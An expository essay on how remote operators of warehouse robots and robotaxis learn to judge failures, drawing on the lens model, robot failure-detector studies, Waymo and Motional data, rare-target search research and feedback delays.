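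A researcher who uses the lens model fits two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the person's judgment. Each is a weighted sum, so a feature that matters a lot gets a large weight. The person judges well to the extent that her weights match those that predict the outcome. An equation published in 1964 makes this exact:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

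All five quantities are correlations, for which 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement | How closely the person's judgments follow the outcomes |
| R_e | Environmental predictability | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes |
| R_s | Consistency | How well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the person's judgments |
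| G | Matching | How closely the predictions of the two formulas agree |
| C | Unmodelled knowledge | How far the errors of the two formulas go together |

Suppose two remote operators each estimate how likely an arm is to drop an item. They are equally skilled, with G and R_s both at 0.9, and C is 0. The cues on the first operator's screen predict drops well, with an R_e of 0.9, so her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The second operator's cues have an R_e of only 0.4, so his accuracy is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 0.32. Even if he weighted every cue perfectly and consistently, he would reach only 0.4. A manager who saw only the two accuracy figures might conclude that he needed more training, although the gap between the operators comes entirely from their cues.

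The second half of the equation covers what the formulas miss. The cues explain a share R_e² of the variation in outcomes, so the first square root reflects how much they leave unexplained. The other square root does the same for the person's judgments. If the two unexplained parts are positively correlated, the person probably knows something that the analyst left out. She may be using an extra cue, or combining cues in a way that a weighted sum cannot express, for instance by treating a bag as risky only when it is both shiny and half empty. If this correlation, C, were 0.5 for the second operator, the second half of the equation would add about 0.20 and raise his accuracy to 0.52. The analyst should then ask him what he is looking at, because the R_e of 0.4 understates how predictable his environment is.

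### Average results

In their 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth combined lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments in total. The averages below come from this working paper. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers. Kaufmann and her colleagues analysed 49 tasks from 31 studies. They first corrected only for error from small samples, then also for flaws such as unreliable measurement.

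| Average | Karelaia and Hogarth | Kaufmann and colleagues, sampling error only | Kaufmann and colleagues, further corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement (r_a) | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predictability (R_e) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Unmodelled knowledge (C) | 0.05 | Left out | Left out |

The two analyses' results are closer than the top row suggests. Kaufmann and her colleagues excluded studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, to keep conditions close to those of everyday work. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average achievement of 0.44 in the tasks without learning trials. A figure around 0.4 is therefore a better comparison than 0.55 for operators who seldom hear how their cases turned out.

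Karelaia and Hogarth also found that people matched the environment about equally well whether it was noisy or predictable, so it is reasonable to hold skill constant, as in the example of the two operators. In field studies, however, people applied their own rules less consistently when the environment was less predictable. An erratic robot may therefore reduce an operator's accuracy both by making the cues less informative and by making her judgments less consistent.

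Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. An operator's screen usually shows many more than three cues. Neither analysis found that experts were clearly more accurate than novices. But experts and novices mostly faced different tasks, and Kaufmann and colleagues found only one study that compared them directly, so this is weak evidence about any one occupation.

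### Testing a company's own records

A company can estimate how predictable its robots' failures are by fitting a model that predicts failure from what the operator can see. It first has to choose one judgment and a checkable outcome, such as whether the arm drops the item within ten seconds. The records must include successful attempts and contain only what was on the operator's screen at the time. The analyst fits the model to some of the cases and tests it on others, preferably from different sites or later weeks. If the model beats a rule that always predicts the most common outcome, by more than luck would explain, the records contain valid cues.

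If the model predicts poorly, the analyst may have left out the right cue, had too few cases or used too simple a formula. A model that predicts well may be using differences between images that are too faint for a person to see. Such a cue is valid, but an operator can't use it unless the display makes it visible.

A model can also predict failures better than chance without detecting that anything is going wrong. If an arm stacks cups well but folds towels badly, the model only has to recognise a towel. Operators can and should learn that towels are difficult, but knowing this won't help them predict which attempt at folding a towel is about to fail. The analyst has to compare attempts at the same task to find out whether there are cues that predict this.

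### Failure detectors for learned policies

Engineers have run tests much like this one on robots controlled by learned policies. Many are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that such models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on but only 30–60% at new ones, so engineers want an alarm that signals the robot to stop or ask for help.

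The detector in *SAFE* uses the numbers that the policy computes internally just before it produces a movement. *SAFE* trained it on successful and failed attempts, labelled only by how each one ended, and held some tasks back for testing. On the held-back simulated tasks, the better version scored 78 on average, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Given one failed and one successful attempt at random, it would give the failed one the higher risk score about 78% of the time. It scored 81 on familiar tasks, and the small drop suggests that some signs of failure are common to different tasks. In tests on a real arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, the detector did at least as well as the rival methods.

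In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead trained their system, FAIL-Detect, only on successful attempts. It raises an alarm when the images, the robot's state or its planned movements look unlike those of a success. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that trigger no alarm. Guessing gives 50%. The best variant in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use only the best variant each time, and the hardware tests involved only about 50 attempts each, but they are still well above chance.

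An alarm can serve as a warning only if it comes early enough. One older method that Xu and colleagues tested usually raised its alarm after a successful attempt would already have ended, when the elapsed time alone would have shown that something was wrong. FAIL-Detect's better variants were faster. But the scores in *SAFE* use the highest reading from the whole attempt, which may come after the mistake, so they don't by themselves show how much can be foreseen.

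In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by marking when each failure began, which they defined as an obvious mistake or a stall bad enough to need intervention. Their dataset contains 3,180 annotated attempts. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, on what happened before the failure and counted an alarm as early only if it came no later than the marked moment. On new tasks, VLA-TuG improved on the strongest comparable detector by up to 30% on their measure of early detection. There are therefore signs of trouble before the mistake, at least inside the policy, but they are less dependable in new situations, where the detector stayed within its promised false-alarm rate in only 40–86% of the runs for which the researchers could certify a threshold.

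### Signals in the video and inside the policy

A remote operator sees the camera images but not the policy's internal numbers, so it matters whether signs of failure appear in the images or in those numbers. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses only camera images, then added a second part that predicts the outcome of the robot's next planned movements. They compared both versions with the SAFE detector on ten simulated tasks, using two policies, OpenVLA and π0.

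| Measure and policy | SAFE detector, internal numbers | ReAP, camera images only | ReAP, images and planned movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, OpenVLA | 69% | 74% | 77% |
| Balanced accuracy, π0 | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Average time of first alarm, OpenVLA | 64% of the attempt | 45% | 33% |
| Average time of first alarm, π0 | 38% of the attempt | 47% | 40% |

The alarm times count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the attempt. With OpenVLA, the camera detector was more accurate and raised alarms earlier than the detector that read the policy's internal numbers. With π0, it was slightly less accurate and slightly later. Much of the information about failure is therefore in the video. However, Liu and colleagues timed alarms relative to the length of the attempt, not the moment when things went wrong, so an early alarm may partly reflect which tasks are difficult for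 the policy.

Many alarms also coincide with events a person could see. Xu and colleagues describe alarms when a gripper lost hold of a square block and when a hammer slipped as one arm passed it to the other. In *SAFE*, alarms followed an object slipping out of the gripper or the robot freezing. These events are good cues that a failure has occurred. To prevent the failure, an operator would need cues from a few seconds earlier, and the examples don't show that a person could see those.

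The camera detector did better for both policies when it was also given the robot's planned movements. An operator who sees only the video lacks this information, but a company can put it on the screen, as Zoox does for its vehicles. It could also display some of the signals from inside the policy. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that checks whether the policy's internal numbers are unusual and whether its successive plans agree with each other. The screen could show a simple warning when the plans disagree, and operators would then have to learn how reliably it predicts failure.

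All these results come from robot arms. They support the idea that warehouse and household robots give visible signs of failure. A robotaxi company would still have to run the test on its own recordings, because a car that stops for a shadow gives different signs from an arm that loses its grip.

### How well people can predict failures

A detector's score does not show how well a person would do with the same images. People can recognise many failures after the fact, and both *SAFE* and Podolinsky and colleagues relied on human judgment to mark when a failure began or when somebody should have stepped in. But judging a failure is much easier for someone who has the whole recording and knows the attempt failed than for an operator watching live.

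*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) examines a related judgment, whether people would want a robot to do a task in their home. Participants first learned, for example, that a robot estimated it could pour corn into a pan 8 times out of 10, that it might spill the corn, and that it had succeeded 3 times out of 5 at pouring milk. Success rates help people decide whether to let a robot start, but an operator who answers a fallback request needs more specific information, because she already knows that this attempt is in trouble.

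Average success can be much easier to predict than single failures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a model that receives the first camera image and the robot's movements and generates a video of what will follow. The researchers used it to estimate the success rates of six policies over 90 sessions each, with GPT-5 judging the generated videos. The estimates correlated at 0.983 with the real success rates. This is a small test, with only six policies. A predictor can also get an average right while being wrong about many individual sessions, as long as its errors cancel out. Similarly, an operator may know that a robot fails at a third of its towels without being able to predict which towels it will fail at.

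To measure how well operators can foresee failures, a company could cut its recordings of failed attempts a few seconds before the marked failure, mix in successful attempts cut at similar points, and ask operators how likely each one is to fail. If a camera-only detector beats chance on these clips and experienced operators do not, the video contains cues that the operators have not learned or cannot see. If the operators do better than the detector, they know something the analyst has missed.

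### One symptom with several causes

An operator who can predict when a robot will fail may still be unable to tell why it failed. Suppose engineers examine 100 dropped bags and find that a leaking suction cup caused 60 of the drops and a camera error caused the other 40. If both kinds of drop look identical on the screen, the operator's best strategy is to blame the suction cup every time, and she will be right in 60% of cases. Watching more drops would not improve her accuracy, but a reading of the air pressure in the cup might let even a new operator tell the causes apart.

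Learned policies make this problem worse because they can fail in the same way for different reasons. Xu and colleagues point out that these policies choose their movements partly at random, so a policy can fail because it happened to choose a poor one. It can also fail because the scene is unlike anything in its training data. Either way, the operator may see an arm close its gripper beside a towel. Trying again makes sense after an unlucky choice but is less likely to help if the policy can't handle the towel. Repeated failures provide some evidence, since three misses in a row make bad luck a less likely explanation.

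VLA-TuG partly diagnoses failures by sorting them into ten kinds, such as a failed grasp, a failed placement or a lack of progress. On new tasks, the right kind was among its top three predictions up to 44% more often than with a rule based on the most common kinds. But these labels describe what went wrong, not why, so a leaking suction cup and a camera error would both count as a failed grasp.

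To test whether its screens give valid cues to the causes of failures, a company needs causes confirmed by engineers' inspections or the robot's logs. It should not use the diagnoses that operators entered when they closed their cases. A model fitted to those diagnoses would measure how well the cues predict operators' judgments (R_s in the lens model), and it could predict them very well even if the operators were usually wrong.

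### What a software update changes

A robot company can change how its machines behave overnight, whereas a fire commander's knowledge of how water acts on a fire stays useful for a whole career. In lens model terms, an update changes the weights that connect cues to outcomes, while the operator's own weights stay the same. Suppose this lowers her matching from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves predictability and consistency at 0.9. Her accuracy falls from 0.73 to about 0.41, even though the new version may be just as predictable as the old one. She may also feel just as sure of her judgments, because she is applying her rules as steadily as before.

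In two 2019 papers, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this problem in settings where a system gives a recommendation and a person decides whether to accept it. *Beyond Accuracy* examined how people learn a system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. People worked better with a system whose errors followed a simple and consistent rule. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* then showed that an update can make a system more accurate but the person and system together less accurate, if the new version makes mistakes where the person had learned to trust it. Participants did simple tasks and received feedback, so an operator who rarely hears about her mistakes would probably take longer to notice such a change.

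Later work treated this as a problem for designers to fix. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argued for updates that fit what users have already learned, citing a news story about Tesla's over-the-air updates confusing some owners. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considered more broadly how to train a system for the whole team's performance. These papers predate vision-language-action models, and an engineer who retrains a large policy has less control over where new errors occur than the designer of a simple experiment does.

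Comparing OpenVLA with π0 gives an idea of how much can change when a company replaces one policy with another. On the same ten tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 54% of attempts and π0 in 80%. The same camera-based method detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 74% for OpenVLA and 84% for π0. The objects were the same, so the difference came from the policies. Most updates are smaller than this. A company can find out how disruptive an update is by fitting its prediction model to cases from the old version and testing it on cases from the new one. If accuracy drops sharply, the company has good reason to tell operators which of their habits no longer apply.

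### Cues for the five judgments

The case for valid cues is strongest for reading the scene. The camera-only detector's results show that images contain much of the information needed to detect failures, and people could mark failures in recordings. But cameras don't capture sound or touch, which Xu and colleagues suggest could help detectors. Both would also help an operator judge whether a bag is slipping.

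Some cues also help predict what the robot will do next, but they are weaker and specific to a particular robot and software version. Failure detectors tested on new tasks do clearly better than chance but still make many mistakes. An operator who can see the robot's planned movements has a better basis for prediction than one who sees only the video. Even a perfectly valid cue can be too rare to learn, so how often the operator encounters each kind of failure is a separate question.

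The operator's screen may show clearly that a grasp has failed but give no hint of the cause. A company should assume that operators cannot diagnose causes from video alone until a test comparing their diagnoses with confirmed causes shows otherwise. Pressure readings, error logs and a record of recent attempts can make some causes easy to distinguish, so operators may be able to diagnose some faults but not others on the same robot.

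Choosing a recovery is harder to test from records, because records show only the outcome of the action the operator took. If operators save restarts for the worst cases, restarts will look less effective than they are. A fairer test would try different safe responses to similar stops, in simulation or by assigning them at random. There is some reason to expect valid cues, because Podolinsky and colleagues report that real robots succeeded more often when VLA-TuG's warnings and its prediction of the failure type guided a correction to the policy.

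An operator may not notice when a situation is unfamiliar to the robot. Xu and colleagues trained a robot to clean up spills with white and grey towels, and it usually failed when they gave it a green one. When they kept the alarm threshold from the original settings, most of their detectors became far too cautious in changed conditions like this, and some marked nearly every attempt as a failure, including successful ones. The change was easy to detect, but detecting it did not show which attempts would fail. An operator, however, would have no reason to find a green towel strange, because her sense of what is unusual comes from her own life rather than the robot's training. She could learn to notice such cases if the company showed her what the robot had trained on, or displayed a signal when the current scene was unlike it.

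## Counting how often an operator meets each kind of failure

How many cases of a failure each operator gets depends on how often the failure happens, how much the fleet works, and how many people share the requests. Waymo has published enough for a rough estimate.

### From fleet miles to cases per person

In February 2026, Waymo reported that its cars drove over 4 million miles a week, with about 70 agents on duty at any time. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) later reported that the fleet was adding about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, or 3.8 million a week, which is close to Waymo's figure. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet covers 208 million miles a year.

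If each agent works 40 of the week's 168 hours, keeping one post filled round the clock takes 4.2 people, and keeping 70 posts filled takes 294. Both the 40-hour week and the headcount are assumptions. Holidays, sickness and training would raise the headcount and lower every figure per person.

The calculation is then

cases per person per year = failures per mile × fleet miles per year ÷ number of people.

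Suppose one type of failure leads to a fallback request once per million miles. The fleet would then produce 208 cases a year, or about 0.7 per staff member. If requests go to staff at random, about 49% of them would see no case in a year, 35% would see one and 16% would see two or more. If the failure happens once per 10 million miles, each person would wait about 14 years for a case on average.

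| Assumed failure rate | Cases a year in the fleet | Cases a year per person, 294 people | Share of the 294 who see none in a year | Cases a year per person, 30 specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 100,000 miles | 2,080 | 7.1 | Under 0.1% | 69 |
| Once per million miles | 208 | 0.7 | 49% | 6.9 |
| Once per 10 million miles | 21 | 0.07 | 93% | 0.7 |

These failure rates are invented, but a recall gives some idea of real ones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The Washington Times (2026) listed 13 such incidents between April 11 and May 18. If there were no others in the roughly 100 million miles of that half-year, the rate was about one per 8 million miles, near the bottom row of the table.

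Even that probably overstates what operators saw. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone won't request help with it, so some failures never lead to a fallback request. A company that counts failures from its crash or recall records will therefore overestimate its operators' experience.

### Undisclosed request rates

Request logs would give a much better count than miles. However, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their operators intervene. Interiano wrote only that the frequency varies at Aurora. May Mobility replied that such figures change quickly and are not comparable between companies. Waymo keeps figures by city and time of day but regards them as trade secrets.

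May Mobility's objection has some merit if the aim is to rank companies, but it does not apply to a company that wants to know what its own operators have experienced. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, so it could list the cases each agent has handled by type, without sharing the list outside the company.

Such a list should separate the requests an operator settled from those the car settled first, which are the majority at Waymo. If the car settled 80% of the cases in the example first, each operator would settle only about 0.14 a year. The cases the car settled might still teach operators something about how the scene looks, but would give them less practice in deciding.

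Because the companies withhold their total number of requests, outsiders also cannot work out prevalence, the share of cases that contain the event to be recognised. It would be tiny even if requests were infrequent. If Waymo's cars sent a request every 1,000 miles, there would be 208,000 requests a year, and a failure that occurs once per million miles would account for one in 1,000. With a request every 50 miles, it would account for one in 20,000. The true request rate is probably well above one per 1,000 miles, because at that rate each of the 70 posts would receive only about eight brief requests a day.

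### How finely to class the failures

All of these counts depend on how broadly the company defines each class. If it puts everything involving road works into one class, each operator may have dozens of cases. If it divides a class of 208 cases into ten equally common kinds, each operator gets an average of 0.07 cases of each kind a year.

The failures in the freeway recall can be grouped in several ways. In the Phoenix area, the cars drove past signs about ramp closures, and in the San Francisco Bay Area they drove between the cones of a closed lane. NHTSA also describes two possible causes. A car might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard, or it might fail to recognise the construction zone. An operator could therefore have seen 13 cases of one failure, six of one and seven of another, or some unknown split by cause.

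A second Waymo recall involves an even narrower category of failure. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which the car had followed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. Cars seldom meet this situation, though they meet officers directing traffic fairly often, and practice with ordinary traffic direction may not prepare an operator for it.

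As a working rule, two cases belong in the same class if the same cues should lead the operator to the same answer. The classes will therefore differ across her five judgments. Signs and cones may both give her good practice at seeing that a road is closed, but the two causes in NHTSA's report need separate counts if she has to diagnose why the car went in. The company should define the classes before it looks at the numbers, because a manager who wants to report ample experience could otherwise choose a class broad enough to show it.

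Rare failures can also be common as a group. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each of which occurs once per 10 million miles. Together they produce 20,800 cases a year, or about 71 per person, so an operator meets one every few working days. But only two or three of her 71 cases will be of a kind she has already seen that year. She will rightly feel that she has seen a lot of trouble, but she will have had almost no chance to learn any one kind by repetition. The exceptions are kinds distinctive enough to learn from a case or two. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's expansion to 15 American cities keeps bringing its cars into new and unexpected situations.

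### When engineering removes the common cases

Motional has given the clearest public account of how the mix of requests changes. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles, such as something blocking a lane. By March 2026, according to Motional's letter, its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, and the share had fallen to about 6%.

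Motional did not publish totals, so the fall in static obstacles' share could reflect an increase in other requests. But suppose other requests stayed as frequent as before. Of every 1,000 interactions in 2022, 900 were about static obstacles and 100 were about everything else. For obstacle requests to make up 6% of the new total, they must have fallen from 900 to about 6, leaving about 106 interactions in all. Operators would then see very few of the cases they had become good at handling in 2022.

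How often she meets the remaining kinds depends on staffing. If the company keeps the same number of operators, each sees as many of these cases as before, with long idle stretches in between. If it cuts the team in proportion to the work, each remaining operator sees more than nine times as many. Automation can therefore give operators more practice with rare failures, because the number each one sees depends on how many miles of driving she covers. McNamara's letter is consistent with this, reporting that requests per mile have fallen and that staffing will too. However, a company can't cut indefinitely, because it needs enough operators for its busiest hours.

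The cases that engineers remove first tend to be those that operators could have learned to handle. Motional says that path plans reviewed by its operators can become training data for the car. A common problem gives both the operator and the software many examples to learn from, but once the software has learned to handle it, the operator stops getting those requests. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a general form of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, while taking away the routine work that kept her in practice.

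Companies should not assume that a fix has ended a type of failure. US investigators are examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A company that stopped having its operators work on this failure once the update went out would have left them out of practice while the failure was still happening.

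Decisions about where to drive also affect how often operators meet each kind of failure. In November 2026, Waymo stopped driving on US freeways after California barred its cars from them. Its operators will meet no freeway construction zones until the cars return, and some will then handle them for the first time or after a long gap.

### A burst of similar requests

A yearly average also doesn't show when the cases arrive. Of the 13 freeway incidents, 12 happened on two days. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 is a larger example, and in that case the cars are known to have sent requests for help.

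The power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The requests came faster than agents could answer them, and the delays added to congestion in some places. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software was at fault.

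Waymo did not say how many requests there were. If one crossing in ten produced a request, there were 700, an average of 2.4 for each of the 294 agents. But only agents on duty receive requests. If the 70 on duty handled them all, each got ten and the other 224 got none.

Ten requests from one evening also teach an agent less than ten separate cases would. They shared a city, a cause and a software version, so an agent could not learn which features would recur in the next power cut and which belonged only to this one. The cars also affected each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. An agent who answered one car's question at a time could give ten correct answers without learning how to clear the street. With a queue building up, she also had little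 time to find out the result of one answer before giving the next.

Research on memory gives another reason to discount a burst of failures. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda et al., 2006) reviewed the evidence and found that people remembered about 47% of material when they spaced out their study and 37% when they studied it all at once. The review mostly covered memory for words and facts. *Learning Concepts and Categories* (Kornell and Bjork, 2008) tested something closer to an operator's task, learning to recognise the styles of unfamiliar painters. People identified new paintings better if they had seen each artist's work mixed in with that of others than if they had seen it in a block, yet most believed that the blocks had taught them at least as well. An agent who worked through the power cut may likewise overestimate how much they learned from it.

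What she learned may have quickly become outdated. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. If the change works, operators will get fewer such requests in the next outage, and the remaining ones will come from cars that behave differently.

### Missing what is rare

People also miss more of the things they already know how to recognise when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Volunteers gave up searching sooner when they seldom found anything, although the tools were no harder to see.

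Professionals with years of training show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

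An operator's work differs from these searches because something is nearly always wrong when a robot calls for help, and only particular kinds of failure are rare. Mitroff and Biggs studied a situation closer to this in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), using millions of searches by people playing a phone game about airport security. The players often found forbidden items, but some items appeared far less often than others. Players caught 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

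A failure behind one request in 1,000 would fall into the second group, and one behind one in 20,000 would be far rarer than anything in it. The 27% figure is not a direct estimate for operators, because the players were amateurs with nothing at stake, some may never have learned what the rarest items looked like, and a stopped car is usually easier to see than a knife in a suitcase. But operators can also find a rare failure hard to tell from a common one, and they answer in seconds.

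Part of the effect comes from people demanding more evidence before they report a target. In a 2007 follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people could still tell images with a target from those without one, but had become more reluctant to say that a target was there. That can be reasonable. Suppose a dangerous failure lies behind one request in 1,000, and missing it is no worse than a false alarm. An operator who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report the failure only if what she sees is at least 999 times as likely with it as without it. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 1, and she should report the failure whenever the evidence favours it at all. A company that counts every error equally when it scores its operators encourages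 them to use the first threshold.

### Learning that a rare event does not happen

People who learn the odds from their own experience tend to act as though rare events were less likely than they are. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev measured this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read a description of the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had to learn the odds by drawing from two decks as often as they liked.

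The main reason is that many participants had never seen the large loss. People typically drew about 15 times in all, or roughly seven times from each deck, and an event with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven draws 48% of the time. More draws would have helped, but perhaps less than one would hope. In Barron and Erev (2003), people made the same choice hundreds of times, saw the outcome after each, and still gave rare events too little weight. Recent results seemed to influence them more than the whole record.

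An operator's experience can mislead her when she has a favourite answer that nearly always works. Suppose that telling a stopped car to go around an obstacle leads to a dangerous situation once in 200 times. After giving that instruction 50 times, 78% of operators will never have seen it lead to danger. Their confidence comes from an accurate memory of what happened to them, so asking them to review their experience won't correct it.

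The few operators who did meet the danger will overestimate it, because one bad result in 50 looks like a risk of 2%, four times the true figure. Two experienced operators may therefore have quite different intuitions about the same answer because one of them was unlucky. Their combined records would give a better estimate than either person's memory.

### Sending the rare cases to specialists

The simplest way to give each operator more cases is to divide them among fewer operators. If Waymo sent all 208 cases in the example to 30 specialists, each would get about seven a year, or one every seven or eight weeks. The figure of 30 is an assumption, because Waymo has not published the size of its senior team for complex events. Waymo already certifies agents for particular requests, so it could use that system to send these cases to specialists.

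Specialists also see the failure in a larger share of the requests they handle. Suppose operators passed them 5,000 difficult requests a year, including the 208. The failure would then cause about one request in 24, compared with one in 1,000 or fewer for the whole staff. If the experiments apply here, people who see the failure that often are more likely to notice it.

Round-the-clock cover limits how small a company can make its team of specialists. Each post takes 4.2 people, so 30 specialists fill only about seven posts. Five people could just about keep one post filled, and each would get about 42 of the 208 cases a year, but one specialist on duty would be useless in a power cut. If a failure occurs once per 10 million miles, each member of a team of five would get only about four cases a year, and each member of a team of 30 would get no more than the general staff get of the more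 common failure. Some situations, such as the one for which Waymo built its creeping tool, give nobody any real practice.

Specialisation may improve diagnosis and the choice of a recovery, but unless the car labels a rare case correctly, an ordinary operator has to spot it before the specialists can help. She may find this harder as the company diverts more cases, because she gets less experience of what to look for. Companies can reduce this risk by passing on requests for broad reasons that need no diagnosis, such as any closed road or any car that has rejected two suggestions.

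### Warehouse picking

An operator who helps picking robots may get more cases in a shift than a robotaxi agent gets in years. Suppose one operator looks after 20 arms, each of which attempts 600 picks an hour and needs help with 1% of them. These are again assumptions, and a good system may need help less often. The operator would receive 120 requests an hour, or 900 in a shift of seven and a half hours. A kind of failure that causes one request in 1,000 would turn up about 0.9 times a shift, or about 200 times in a year of 230 shifts. One operator would therefore see it nearly as often in a year as Waymo's whole fleet would see a failure that occurs once per million miles.

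She would also meet them on different days and among other kinds of failure, which is much better for learning than meeting them in a burst. Mistakes usually do little harm, so the company can leave these cases with ordinary operators to build up their experience. The company still has to count how often each type comes up. A torn bag may come up every hour, but a damaged battery that could catch fire may not come up in years, and an operator who has handled 200,000 requests may never have seen one.

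## Tracing what an operator learns after each decision

An operator can answer thousands of requests and learn little if she never finds out which answers were right. Outcome feedback (information about how a decision turned out) helps only if it reaches the person who made the decision, in a form she can connect with what she saw at the time. A company may store a complete recording of an event and still give the operator no feedback on it.

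### Following one answer

A company can check what its operators learn by tracing what happens after a single decision. Suppose a warehouse arm stalls at 10:02, and an operator marks where it should grip a bag of rice. The arm lifts the bag onto a conveyor, her screen closes, and the next request arrives. At 10:20, a packer finds that the suction cup has torn the bag. He throws it away and records it as damaged stock, but the operator doesn't find out and still believes she solved the problem.

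Five questions show where the information got lost:

1. What did she judge, and what fact would show whether she was right?
2. When does anyone first know that fact?
3. Does anyone record it and connect it with her answer?
4. When, if ever, does she hear about it?
5. Can she then still see or remember the original scene well enough to work out which cue she missed?

The relevant outcome here is whether the bag arrived intact. Eighteen minutes after the operator answered, the packer knew the bag was damaged and recorded it, but nobody connected the damage with the grip, so the trace ends at the third question.

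The company should include answers that appeared to go well, because some of them are unnoticed mistakes. It should also trace each kind of judgment separately. A person teleoperating a household robot sees the effect of every movement immediately, so she gets excellent feedback on reach and grip. But if she puts a hot pan on a shelf that can't take the heat, the owner may not discover the damage until after she has disconnected.

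Feedback can fail in four ways:

| Defect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The operator learns the result too late to connect it with what she saw | A team leader discusses an answer with her three weeks after she gave it |
| Ambiguity | The result has more than one possible explanation | A car ignores her suggested path, either because the path was bad or because a cyclist happened to come by |
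| Selective feedback | She sees results for some choices and not for others | She tells a car to wait and never learns whether it could have gone safely |
| Feedback on a proxy | She sees a result that is easy to observe instead of the one that matters | The robot starts moving again, so her answer seems right |

Feedback can have several of these defects at once, and fixing one may leave the others in place. The operator with the torn bag promptly saw the arm move, but that movement was only a proxy for the outcome. Showing it to her sooner would make her confident sooner without improving her judgment.

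### Delays of a few seconds

Some laboratory evidence suggests that even short delays in feedback interfere with learning to recognise patterns. For *Delayed Feedback Effects on Rule-Based and Information-Integration Category Learning* (2003), Maddox, Ashby and Bohil had people sort simple images into categories and told them after each answer whether it was correct. Some categories followed a rule that a person could state, such as a cut-off on one feature. Others required people to combine two features in a way that is hard to put into words. Delaying the feedback by 2.5 seconds made people less accurate on the categories that combined features, while delays of up to 10 seconds made no difference on those with a rule they could state.

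This seems to be a problem for intuition, because experts such as the neonatal nurses often can't put into words what they recognise. The researchers took their results as evidence that people have two learning systems, one of which needs almost immediate feedback.

Dunn, Newell and Kalish challenged that reading in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning* (2012). In these experiments, another image fills the screen while people wait for feedback. Dunn and colleagues found that the delay harmed learning of the second kind of category in particular when this image resembled the ones people were sorting, but not when it looked quite different. The delay may therefore do harm because a similar image interferes with memory of the one just sorted. In that case, the experiments do not show that there are two learning systems.

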